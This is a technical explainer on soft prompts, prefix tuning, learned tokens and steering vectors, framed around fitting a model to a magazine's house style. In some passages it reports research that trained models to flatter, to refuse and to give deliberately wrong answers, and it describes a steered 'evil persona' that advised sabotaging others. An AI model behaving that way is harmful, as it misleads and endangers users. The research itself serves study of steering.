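The vectors need starting values. Lester and colleagues tried random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a review. Starting from the answers worked best in smaller versions of T5, Google's text-to-text model, but the choice made no difference in the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters. The editor has no fixed set of answers, but the vectors could start from the embeddings of words in a draft style guide.

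On eight language-understanding tasks, the 11-billion-parameter model did as well with a soft prompt as with fine-tuned weights, but smaller models did worse with the soft prompt. Even a single vector gave good results at 11 billion parameters, and using more than 20 vectors helped only slightly at any model size. But most of these tasks have answers of a word or two, so the results are weak evidence of how many vectors a prose style needs.

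A soft prompt can also fail to override output patterns a model learned in training. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text, and its outputs always began with a special marker. When Lester and colleagues trained prompts for that version, some mid-sized models never produced a valid answer on many tasks. Training the model further on ordinary text fixed this. An assistant model's usual tone may be similarly hard to override through the input alone.

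### Prefix tuning

At every layer, each position supplies a key and a value to attention. Later positions use the keys to decide how much weight to give each value. In prompt tuning, the frozen layers compute the prompt's keys and values from the trained input vectors. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, introduced, trains the keys and values themselves. If $h_i$ stands for all the keys and values at position $i$, then

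$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_i & \text{if } i \text{ is in the prefix,} \\ \mathrm{LM}(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $P_i$ is a row of trainable numbers and $z_i$ is the token at position $i$. The model processes the outline and the article as usual, except that they can attend to the prefix at every layer.

Li and Liang found that training $P$ directly was unstable, so they trained a smaller table of numbers and a large network that expands it into $P$. After training, they kept only $P$.

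"Prefix-Tuning" ran the model on real words and used the resulting activations as starting values for the trained vectors. This mattered most with few training examples, where random starting values gave poor and variable results. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated ones such as "elephant", but both were better than random starting values.

Li and Liang also tested how much the extra layers contribute. They had GPT-2 Medium turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences and scored the output with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference texts.

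| What they trained | BLEU |
|---|---:|
| 1 input vector | 48.1 |
| 10 input vectors | 62.2 |
| 20 input vectors | 61.9 |
| Prefix at every layer | 69.7 |
| All the weights | 68.2 |

Training only the input vectors worked clearly less well here, although it was enough for Lester and colleagues' largest model. GPT-2 Medium has only about 345 million parameters, and Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts worked badly on small models. The tasks also differ, since describing a restaurant takes a whole sentence rather than a short answer. The two studies don't show which method a current model would need for a 400-word article.

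With training sets of 50 to 500 examples, prefix tuning beat fine-tuning on the restaurant task by an average of 2.9 BLEU points, and the gap narrowed as the training sets grew. Lengthening the prefix beyond 10 positions for the table task, or 200 for summarizing news, continued to lower the training loss but made test scores slightly worse, which suggests overfitting.

### How many numbers each method trains

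The methods differ greatly in size. The table assumes a model with 32 layers in which every embedding, key and value has 4,096 numbers.

| What the editor trains | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---:|---:|
| One learned token | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 20 soft tokens | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| Prefix with 20 positions | 20 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 | 5,242,880 |

Many current models use smaller keys and values. Mistral 7B has this width and depth, but its keys and values have only 1,024 numbers each, so the prefix would contain 1,310,720 numbers.

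The editor's 50 articles contain about 20,000 tokens. The prefix in the table has 262 numbers per token of text, while a learned token has about one number for every five tokens of text. The prefix is therefore more likely to overfit, but the learned token can overfit too, since Subramani and colleagues stored whole sentences in vectors of 768 numbers.

A learned token and a steering vector are the same size, so neither has more capacity if the editor fits both to the same articles. But the token occupies only one position in the input, while a steering vector usually acts at many.

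### Learning one new word

Hewitt and colleagues trained a single vector and used it as a word in ordinary sentences. They had tried this in an earlier position paper, with one word for the length of answers and another for their variety. In the larger study, they added an entry to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open chat model, and trained only that entry's embedding. They followed each question with the request "Give me a {new word} answer." The new embedding started as a copy of the embedding of a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single".

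They trained one word for each of seven behaviors, using 700 questions with three pairs of answers each. A stronger model wrote the chosen answer in each pair under an instruction such as "Be as verbose as possible." The rejected answer showed the model's default behavior. They then tested the word on 100 other questions and calculated how much of the gap between default answers and training answers it closed:

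$$\frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{default score}}{\text{training data score} - \text{default score}}.$$

| Target | Default | Training data | New word | Gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long answers (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short answers (words) | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| One-sentence answers (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" (share of words) | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
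| Flattery (rated 1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusals (rated 1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answers (rated 1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average score is 92%. Scores above 100% mean that the word overshot the training data. This would be a fault for an editor, because an exaggerated house style reads like parody. Capping each score at 100% lowers the average to 90%.

Long answers were the exception. An instruction based on Gemma's own descriptions of the learned word closed only 39% of the gap, so the limit may lie in Gemma rather than in the word. It may be hard to get a model this small to write 1,500 words.

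Each of the seven targets began as a written instruction, so the results don't show that a learned word can capture something that ordinary words can't. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared learned words with the instructions behind the training data, using Mistral 7B. For short answers, the learned word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the figures were 69.2% for the word and 85.7% for the instruction.

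Park and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the model's weights, on the same data. The adapter had 3,407,872 numbers compared with the word's 4,096, but it closed only 60.3% of the gap for child-friendly answers. It also made some of the "short" answers repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning, because they trained the adapter with the word's settings and didn't look for better ones.

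Examples in the prompt did much worse than a trained word in Gemma. Hewitt and colleagues showed the model ten questions, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and told it to work out the meaning of a new word from them. This closed an average of 46% of the gap on five of the targets, while the trained words averaged about 100%. But the words were trained on 2,100 examples. The same prompt closed an average of 96% of the gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, though that average combines 140% for using "like" with 41% for giving wrong answers.

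A learned word also depends on the sentences it appears in during training. Words trained only in "Give me a {new word} answer" closed an average of 75% of the gap across several phrasings of the request. Words trained with ten phrasings, plus some that asked for the opposite behavior, closed 96%, but they also trained for about ten times as many steps. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), every training sample for a new token combines the target skill with other skills the model already has. The editor could likewise use articles on many subjects, so that the word picks up the style they share.

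A model can produce a behavior in response to a new word without being able to recognize that behavior. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether two small Qwen models could tell which of two answers showed the behavior that a new word stood for. The models failed 11 of 12 tests when the words were trained only on requests like Hewitt and colleagues'. They almost always passed when the words were trained on direct questions, such as whether a given answer contained the behavior.

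### A loss that uses rejected answers

The editor could train a word with the ordinary loss, which just makes the articles more probable. Hewitt and colleagues got better results with a loss that also uses the rejected answers. In the form that Park and colleagues give, with $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, it is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(r(y^+)\big), \qquad r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p_e(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

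Here $p_e$ is the probability with the current embedding and $p_0$ the probability before training, so $r(y)$ measures how much more probable training has made an answer. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Park and colleagues set the scale, $\beta$, to 0.2.

The comparison term, on the left, comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method. It falls as the chosen answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the term can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The anchor term, on the right, counteracts this by rewarding an increase in the chosen answer's probability. The following changes in log probability are invented.

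| Change for chosen answer | Change for rejected answer | Comparison term | Anchor term | Total loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| −5 | −25 | 0.02 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| +5 | −15 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The chosen answer gains 20 on the rejected one in both of the last two rows, so the comparison term has the same value for both. The anchor term strongly favors the row in which the chosen answer becomes more probable.

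With this loss, Hewitt and colleagues' words closed 92% of the gap on average, versus 70% with the ordinary loss. Most of the difference came from three targets: frequent use of "like" (103% versus 30%), flattery (103% versus 65%) and long answers (37% versus 4%). The ordinary loss did about as well for short and one-sentence answers, and slightly overshot the target for wrong answers.

The editor has no rejected articles, but can have the frozen model write one from each outline, as Popp and colleagues did to build steering vectors. Apart from style, the two articles in each pair should differ as little as possible. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs in which the preferred answer was a stronger model's light revision of the rejected one, and its best benchmark score rose by 7.65 points. When the stronger model wrote its answers from scratch, training with the same loss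 never raised the score above the original. A loss like this uses any difference between the answers, so if the magazine's articles are longer than the model's drafts, the new word may come to mean "long".

### Embeddings that grow too long

Nothing in the loss keeps a trained vector similar in length to ordinary embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that the norm, or length, of their new embeddings could become unusually large. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can do harm. It examines tokens trained to stand for a particular object or style in an image generator. Their norms were often above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary tokens. A prompt for a painting of someone's dog in a Santa hat might then produce the dog but not the hat.

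This happens because each transformer layer rescales its input to a standard size before computing an update, which limits the update's size however long the vector is. Adding an update of length 1 at a right angle turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 20 by only about 3 degrees. A very long vector therefore passes through the layers almost unchanged, and the surrounding words have little influence on it. Kim and colleagues measured an average turn of 21 degrees per layer for ordinary trained tokens and 34 degrees for tokens with a normal length.

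This image model adds position information to each embedding, and long vectors also obscure that information. Most current language models encode position inside attention, so this problem may not affect them.

Kim and colleagues address this by fixing the norm at a value typical of the vocabulary and training only the direction. Shrinking the vector after training restored some of the missing details but could make the image less like the intended subject. *Nemesis* (2024) found that, in models that process both images and text, reducing the norm of soft-prompt vectors at certain positions improved performance, while increasing it could worsen performance.

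Hewitt and colleagues added a penalty to the loss instead:

$$0.1 \times \max(\lVert e \rVert - 1,\; 0).$$

The penalty on an embedding's norm is zero until the norm exceeds 1 and then grows with the excess. Among words trained with many phrasings, the penalty raised the average gap closed from 94% to 106% in the original phrasing. For requests that combined two new words, it lowered the average from 76% to 54%. Africa and Holmes replaced the limit of 1 with the median norm of the model's vocabulary, a sensible change because typical norms differ between models. Removing their penalty barely changed how well models recognized the target behavior. It isn't clear how much large norms matter in practice for language models, but the editor can easily check the norm and compare results with and without a limit.

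### The "likely" experiment

Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to mean "more probable under Gemini", which is the nearest published case to a target that is hard to describe. An answer counted as likely if its average log probability per byte under Gemini was at least 0.03 higher than a reference answer's. If both answers are 500 bytes long, a difference of 0.03 makes one about three million times more probable than the other. The rule is exact, but a writer couldn't tell from it how to write a likely answer.

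They trained this word together with one for short answers and one for answers with many numbers, then compared the new words with prompts containing five examples. The table gives the share of answers that were likely.

| Request | Five exemplars | New words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likely | 28% | 67% |
| Short | 52% | 72% |
| Numerical | 20% | 10% |
| Short and likely | 61% | 74% |
| Numerical and likely | 11% | 24% |

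The trained word for "likely" had more than twice the success rate of the exemplar prompts, but it was based on far more examples. The exemplar prompts contained five samples, while the training set had 176 examples that asked only for a likely answer and more than 400 that combined "likely" with another request. The 176 counted ten times as much as the others in training. A fair test would put hundreds of these examples in the prompt or train the word on five.

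The target also overlaps with brevity. Asking for a short answer with the learned word produced likely answers more often than asking for a likely one did, and 63% of the answers to "likely" requests were short. The plain instruction "be brief" might therefore work well, though Hewitt and colleagues don't report testing it on this target.

They argue that the word means more than "short", because only 4% of answers were short when they asked for numerical and likely answers together. Adding "likely" to the numerical request raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% without making more answers short. But it also reduced the share of numerical answers from 97% to 77%, so some of the gain may come from leaving out numbers. The word probably captures something besides length, though much less than one would infer from the 67%.

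### Copying a trained model into a prompt

The improvements a model gains from reinforcement learning may be another target that instructions can't produce. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, started with pairs of models, one before and one after reinforcement learning had made it better at math, coding or working as an agent. They sampled answers from the improved model, kept the correct ones, and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the original model produce them. In 22 of 23 cases, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement. These figures use the best prompt score measured in each case, so they may be a little optimistic. On one set of math problems, 32 vectors recovered 90.0% of the improvement and 256 vectors recovered 93.1%.

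For one math model, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap in KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the improved one, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions with the same aim closed at most 2.1%. People can describe much of what changed in this case, but telling the model to do it has almost no effect. A search over many instructions might find one that works better. Still, the result suggests that the editor could describe the house style accurately and the model might not write well from the description.

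The trained prompts also worked together. Zhang and colleagues trained four separately, for math, coding, science and following instructions. To prepare each prompt to be combined with the others, they put unrelated text in front of it in half of the training examples. When they placed all four one after another in the input of a 4-billion-parameter model, its average score rose from 50.4 to 67.8, the same as after retraining the weights on all four improved models. A magazine could train one prompt for its general style and another for its obituaries. But the editor has only 50 articles, while Zhang and colleagues could sample new answers from the improved models whenever they needed more data.

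## How prompts act on activations, and where prompting ends

Prompts and steering vectors both change the activations from which a model predicts the next token. A steering vector changes them directly, while a prompt does so only through attention. We can therefore work out what a prompt does by adding extra positions in front of a text and seeing how the output of one attention head changes.

### One attention head with a prefix

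At each token, an attention head computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ that the token can attend to. It gives position $j$ the weight $a_j = \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and outputs the weighted average of the values $v_j$.

Now put a prefix $P$ in front of the content $C$, which for the editor is the outline and the article so far. The average then runs over both groups of positions. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rearrange it as

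$$o_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,o_C + \lambda\,o_P, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} a_j}{\sum_{j \in P} a_j + \sum_{j \in C} a_j}.$$

Here $o_C$ is the head's output without the prefix, $o_P$ is the weighted average of the prefix's values, and $\lambda$ is the prefix's share of the attention. The numbers below are invented.

| Position | Weight | Value | Share without prefix | Share with prefix |
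|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Content token 1 | 3 | (2, 0) | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Content token 2 | 2 | (6, 0) | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Content token 3 | 1 | (0, 6) | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Prefix | 2 | (−1, 5) | | 25.0% |

The prefix has 2 of the 8 units of weight, so $\lambda = 0.25$. The head outputs $(3, 1)$ without the prefix and $0.75 \times (3, 1) + 0.25 \times (-1, 5) = (2, 2)$ with it.

In this example the prefix has the same effect as adding the vector $(-1, 1)$ to the head's output. But the formula can also be written as $o_C + \lambda(o_P - o_C)$, so the prefix moves the output a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward $o_P$. If the output at another token is already $(-1, 5)$, the prefix doesn't change it, whereas a steering vector of $(-1, 1)$ would move it to $(-2, 6)$. The output stays between $o_C$ and $o_P$ however large $\lambda$ gets, but a large enough steering coefficient can move it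 any distance.

The share $\lambda$ also changes from token to token because each token has its own query. It tends to shrink as the text gets longer, while a steering vector added at every token keeps its size. If every position had the same weight, a 20-position prefix in front of a 100-token outline would get 17% of the attention at the start of an article, but only 4% after 400 tokens. With 20,000 tokens of exemplars instead, the share would still be almost 98%. Real heads don't weight positions equally, and training can give prefix positions keys that attract more attention. Still, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also predicts that a prefix has less effect when the input is long relative to it.

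A prefix can be trained without this dilution. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the LLaMA-Adapter method computes attention over the prefix and the content separately, then scales the prefix's output by a trained number and adds it to the head's original output. The content tokens keep their full weights, so this method is closer to steering than ordinary prefix tuning is.

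The formula also covers soft prompts and text prompts. In a model where tokens attend only to earlier positions, the prompt's keys and values don't depend on the text that follows, so recording them at every layer and installing them as a prefix has the same effect as the prompt, provided the position numbers stay the same. Any limit on what a prefix can do therefore also applies to soft prompts, instructions and exemplars. Most prefixes can't be reproduced by a prompt, because they contain keys and values that no input vector would produce.

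### What a prefix cannot change

In the table, the first content token gets one and a half times as much attention as the second, both with and without the prefix. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show that this holds in general. If position $i$ gave position $j$ the share $A_{ij}$ before, the new share is

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}(1 - \lambda_i),$$

so every content token loses the same proportion. If a head attends more to the methodology in an outline than to the conclusion, no prefix at that layer can reverse the order. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

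A prefix can still add a vector to the head's output. With one prefix position, that vector always points in the same direction, and only its size depends on the content. With 20 positions, it can point anywhere in a space of up to 20 dimensions. But Petrov and colleagues found that the head divided its attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the direction hardly varied. They suggest that each trained vector has to both attract attention and supply the right value, and that these requirements conflict.

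These results assume that the content enters the layer unchanged. This holds only at the first layer, where Petrov and colleagues confirmed the prediction in LLaMA. The prefix alters the first layer's output, so the second layer computes different queries and keys, and the relative attention can change. In a simplified two-layer case, Petrov and colleagues find that a prefix can change the second layer's attention, though less flexibly than fine-tuning can.

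They also trained small transformers on lists of digits to see how much the limit matters. A model with one layer and one head learned to sort lists in ascending order with 91% accuracy. After fine-tuning, it sorted them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a one-position prefix instead, its accuracy was 0%. Sorting in descending order requires the head to attend to the largest digits first instead of the smallest, and a one-layer model has no later layer where the prefix could change the attention pattern.

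Another model learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, and the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one of the tasks raised its accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. With a ten-position prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% on a new combination, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, but only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

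Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills the model already has but can't add new ones. The 40-layer failure supports this less strongly than the one-layer failure, because the theorem doesn't rule out success in a deep model, and a longer prefix or different training might have worked. The conclusion is fairly encouraging for the editor, because most of the habits that make up the house style probably appeared in a large model's training data, so a prefix may only need to select and combine them.

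The prefix's limits don't come from a lack of capacity. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which changing a single input vector can produce any output sequence of a given length. When they prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different completions, and they found at least 46,812 different ten-token completions by varying one vector freely. But their constructed transformer looks up the answer in the vector, which real models aren't trained to do.

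Other results also depend on the model. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a transformer and two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit exactly, although changing the weights can. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a model learned to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Soft prompts consistently improved its predictions on new sets of coins, but no prompt could adapt it optimally when the coin was one of two coins with known biases. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) show that, as their title says, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*. Their result holds for some transformers, so it doesn't establish what prompting can do in the one the editor uses.

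*PrefixMemory-Tuning* challenges the idea that prefix tuning performs poorly because attention is fixed. It reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of real language models considerably, and that longer prefixes changed them more, but performance was still bad. This is consistent with the first-layer theorem, since a prefix that takes a large share of the attention changes the overall pattern even if the ratios among content tokens stay the same. But the finding suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to when prefix tuning will fail in a full-sized model.

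### Prompting as steering with a varying strength

The formula for one head says little about the combined effect of many heads and layers. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure that effect directly. They have a model write a response $y$ to a prompt $x'$ that contains an instruction, such as to flatter the user. Then they run the model over the same response twice, once after $x'$ and once after the prompt $x$ without the instruction, and subtract the activations at each response token $i$:

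$$\Delta_i = h_i(x', y) - h_i(x, y).$$

Adding $\Delta_i$ to the uninstructed run's activation at token $i$ gives exactly the activation from the instructed run. Any prompt is therefore equivalent, at that layer, to steering with a different vector for every token.

Ordinary steering would reproduce the prompt's effect if all these vectors had the same direction and length, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that the lengths varied greatly. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to flatter changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The largest changes came at punctuation between sentences and at points where the response could have turned either flattering or neutral. With the house style, they might come at the first words of a paragraph, where the writer chooses between a scene and a statistic.

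The difference at layer 16 includes everything the instruction did in layers 1 to 16. To measure one layer's contribution, Heyman and Vandeputte keep the instructed activations entering that layer, except at the instruction's own tokens, where they substitute activations from an uninstructed run. Layers that affected many tokens alternated with layers that contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, the layer that earlier researchers had found best for adding a steering vector was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one right after it. An editor could use this to narrow the choice of layer without generating and scoring drafts at each one.

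Heyman and Vandeputte then replace the fixed coefficient with one that depends on the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z.$$

The vector $z$ sets the direction, and training fits $z$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match those from the prompt. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 at a full stop and −0.4 mid-phrase, the method adds $1.5\alpha z$ at the full stop and nothing mid-phrase. The role of $w \cdot h$ is similar to that of the query-key dot product in attention.

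Dividing a method's error by the size of the prompt's own effect measures how faithfully the method imitates prompting, with doing nothing scoring 1. For flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, the version that steers at every layer and trains on activations had a lower error from layer 10 onward than switching to another instruction with the same meaning. A constant vector added at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer but below 1 in later layers. The frozen model seems to turn the constant vector into something more like the effect of a prompt, which may be why such a crude method works.

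One direction isn't always enough. For several instructions about format, the activation error barely fell during training, even with a separate coefficient at each token. A house style that covers openings, quotations and endings may also need several directions. Heyman and Vandeputte used written instructions in these experiments, but the subtraction would work just as well with exemplars. The editor could run the model over one article with and without the other 49 in the prompt, and train the steering to reproduce the difference in activations.

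### Matching one added token by changing another

Steering could reproduce a prompt's effect by altering the representation of a token that later tokens attend to, instead of copying the effect at every response token. Zhu and Zhu prove that this can match the prompt's effect exactly for one attention head. In their setting, a prompt token $p$ follows the last input token $t$, and a later token attends to both. Steering leaves out $p$ and adds a vector $r$ to the representation of $t$.

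Suppose the later token gives $t$ a weight of 3 and $p$ a weight of 1, and their values are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 8)$. Together they have a weight of 4 and an average value of $(3, 2)$. If $t$ alone had this weight and this value, the head's output would be the same as with both tokens. So $r$ has to do two things:

1. It has to move the value of $t$ a quarter of the way toward the value of $p$. Adding a quarter of the difference between the two representations does this.
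2. It has to raise the weight of $t$ from 3 to 4 without changing the value again. For this, Zhu and Zhu add a multiple of a vector $z$ that the value matrix maps to zero but that changes how well the key of $t$ fits the query.

The second step requires such a $z$ to exist. It usually does, because a head's values have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. With 4,096 dimensions in the stream and 128 in a value, the value matrix maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero. The construction fails only if the query is insensitive to all of them.

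The theorem covers only one layer, holds the query and all the other representations fixed, and leaves out normalization and position information. In a full model, changing $t$ early on would alter the queries and context in later layers, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim a match across all of them. Even within one layer, a single $r$ has to work for every head at once, which may be impossible.

The same $r$ also has to work for each new token the model writes, and each has a different query. Zhu and Zhu show that the match still holds if the query changes at right angles to two particular directions. If queries have 128 entries, the query can change in at least 126 dimensions without affecting the match. If it moves outside those dimensions, the error grows at most in proportion to how far outside it moves.

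Longer prompts make this harder, because each added token can introduce another direction that matters. Once there are 128 independent directions, the theorem guarantees the match only at the query used to construct $r$, so it offers almost no assurance that one vector could replace the editor's 50 exemplars. Tests with 100 examples on OLMo 3 7B, with normalization and position information included, agreed with the theory: the error grew with distance from the matching queries and was generally larger with more prompt tokens.

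For one behavior, refusing harmful requests, Zhu and Zhu compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors built to imitate a prompt's effect at the first generated token. The two kinds pointed partly in the same direction at every layer they tested. Based on the theorem, they also tried steering only the first few tokens, reasoning that later tokens would attend to the altered ones as they would to a prompt.

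### Steered activations that no text produces

Steering can imitate a prompt, at least at one head, but Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that no text prompt can exactly imitate steering. A function is surjective if it reaches every possible output. Here the function takes a prompt and returns an activation at a chosen layer, and the theorem states that, with probability 1, a steered activation isn't among its outputs.

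The proof treats the model's weights as the random quantity:

1. Take one prompt with steering and another without. Let $g(\Theta)$ be the squared distance between the steered activation and the ordinary one when the weights are $\Theta$. The activations match only if $g(\Theta) = 0$.
2. If the model uses smooth activation functions, $g$ is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability 0.
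3. It is therefore enough to find one set of weights for which $g$ isn't zero. Mishra and colleagues construct one for each case.
4. There are only countably many prompts, so the chance that any of them matches is also 0.

The argument extends from randomly initialized models to trained ones because of an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation. The proof covers random steering vectors and difference-in-means vectors. For difference-in-means vectors, it assumes that each contrast set has at least two texts, that the texts differ in length, and that no position has the same token in every text of a set. Someone could deliberately choose a vector that makes the steered activation equal another prompt's activation at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next token.

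The experiments used three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The first test used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token.

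One of the vectors was meant to give the model an evil persona. When asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, Llama-3.2-1B normally recommended clear goals, strong skills and a network. With the vector, it advised the user not to waste time on mediocre people and not to hesitate to sabotage others. Mishra and colleagues then searched for the text whose activations were closest to the steered ones, choosing the nearest token at each position. This returned the original question word for word, which the model answered normally without steering.

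SipIt checks only a narrow set of candidates, though. It assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, and when it fails at the first position, it has compared only single tokens. It doesn't test prompts that put a long style guide or a set of exemplars before the question.

The other test allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues collected answers that a model wrote while steered with a different vector, which affects whether it declines a request. They put 1 to 64 of these answers, with their questions, before a new question and compared the activations at the new question and its answer with those from steering. In the Llama model, the distance between the two sets of activations was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the model began to show the steered behavior at 32 to 64 examples. In the other two models, the distance grew only slightly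 or stayed level.

So exemplars can lead to similar behavior through different activations. But the distances may exaggerate the difference, because each exemplar's subject and wording also change the activations, and those changes count toward the distance whether or not they affect the behavior.

### How much an exact mismatch matters

The theorem would hold even if the steering vector were too small to have any effect, or if a prompt produced activations so close to the steered ones that the outputs never differed. Similarly, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a ratio of two whole numbers, but there are such ratios arbitrarily close to it.

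The comparison with fractions isn't perfect, because a model accepts prompts only up to some length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous. Suppose activations have 2,048 entries and we divide the range of each into 100 steps, which gives $10^{4096}$ cells. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4229}$ prompts of 900 tokens, more than enough to put one in every cell. Their activations are surely not spread that evenly, so many cells must be empty, and we can't tell by counting alone whether these include the cells that steering reaches. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

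Two prompts can't meet the standard of exact equality either. "Write politely" and "Please write politely" almost surely produce different activations, although both might lead to the same letter. In one of their own tests, Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer in the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it. The model reproduced the text word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones.

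Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which the theorem doesn't account for. The tests gave similar results when Mishra and colleagues rounded the Llama model's weights to 4 bits, so rounding alone doesn't appear to close the gap.

The theorem means that no style guide the editor writes will put the model in exactly the state that a steering vector does, but it doesn't show that the articles will differ. It also doesn't refute the Bayesian account, which treats exemplars and steering as interchangeable, because that account concerns only behavior.

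The theorem is compatible with Zhu and Zhu's result. The token they alter can give a later token the same head output as an added prompt token would, even if no text produces the altered token's representation.

The theorem doesn't cover soft prompts, because their entries can take any value, so the set of them isn't countable. A soft prompt might match a steered activation at one position, since one trained vector has as many entries as one activation. Matching steering throughout a 400-token article would require matching 400 activations with perhaps 20 vectors, which is probably impossible to do exactly. In a preliminary trial, Mishra and colleagues tried and failed to train prefixes of 1 to 15 soft tokens to reproduce particular steered answers. A few failed searches are weak evidence that no such prefix exists, and learning a behavior from many examples is easier than reproducing the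 exact text of one answer.

### Where to draw the line

Whether soft prompts count as prompting depends on how we distinguish prompting from steering. We could distinguish them by whether they use text or vectors, whether they act on the input layer or the inner layers, or whether they add positions or alter existing ones.

| Control | Made of | Enters at | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, exemplars, token-search prompts | Text | Input | Added |
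| Soft prompt or learned word | Vectors | Input | Added |
| Prefix tuning | Vectors | Every layer | Added |
| Steering vector | Vectors | Usually one inner layer | Altered |

If methods are divided by whether they use text or vectors, soft prompts belong with steering. A person might be able to read a text prompt, but nobody can read the vectors. The theorem of Mishra and colleagues also applies only to text prompts.

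If prompting means changing only the model's input, then soft prompts count as prompting, because the frozen layers process them just as they process words. Prefix tuning is closer to steering, because it sets activations in the inner layers directly. Li and Liang consider it more expressive than soft prompts.

The third line groups soft prompts and prefixes with text, because they all take a share $\lambda$ of the attention. This line is the least sharp. Bao and colleagues train steering vectors that act only on a few prompt tokens. According to them, such a vector works mainly by changing the keys and values stored for those tokens, which later tokens attend to as they would to a prefix. The line disappears if someone inserts a placeholder token and adds a trained vector to its embedding. This both adds a position and alters it, and the result is a soft prompt of length one.

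The name "soft prompt" groups soft prompts with text prompts, which fits how they act on the model. But for an editor whose colleagues need to check and correct whatever controls the model, soft prompts are more like steering vectors, because the colleagues can't read or reword either one as text.

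## How fitted prompts fail beyond a small set of examples

A prompt that makes the editor's 50 articles very probable may still produce a poor new article. Suppose that besides sharing a house style, most of the articles are about sailing, nearly all are close to 400 tokens long, and a dozen end with the words "and the tide turned". Each of these features makes the articles easier to predict, so a search that minimizes the loss will use them along with the style. A control overfits when it learns features of the examples used to fit it that new examples lack, and so does worse on the new ones.

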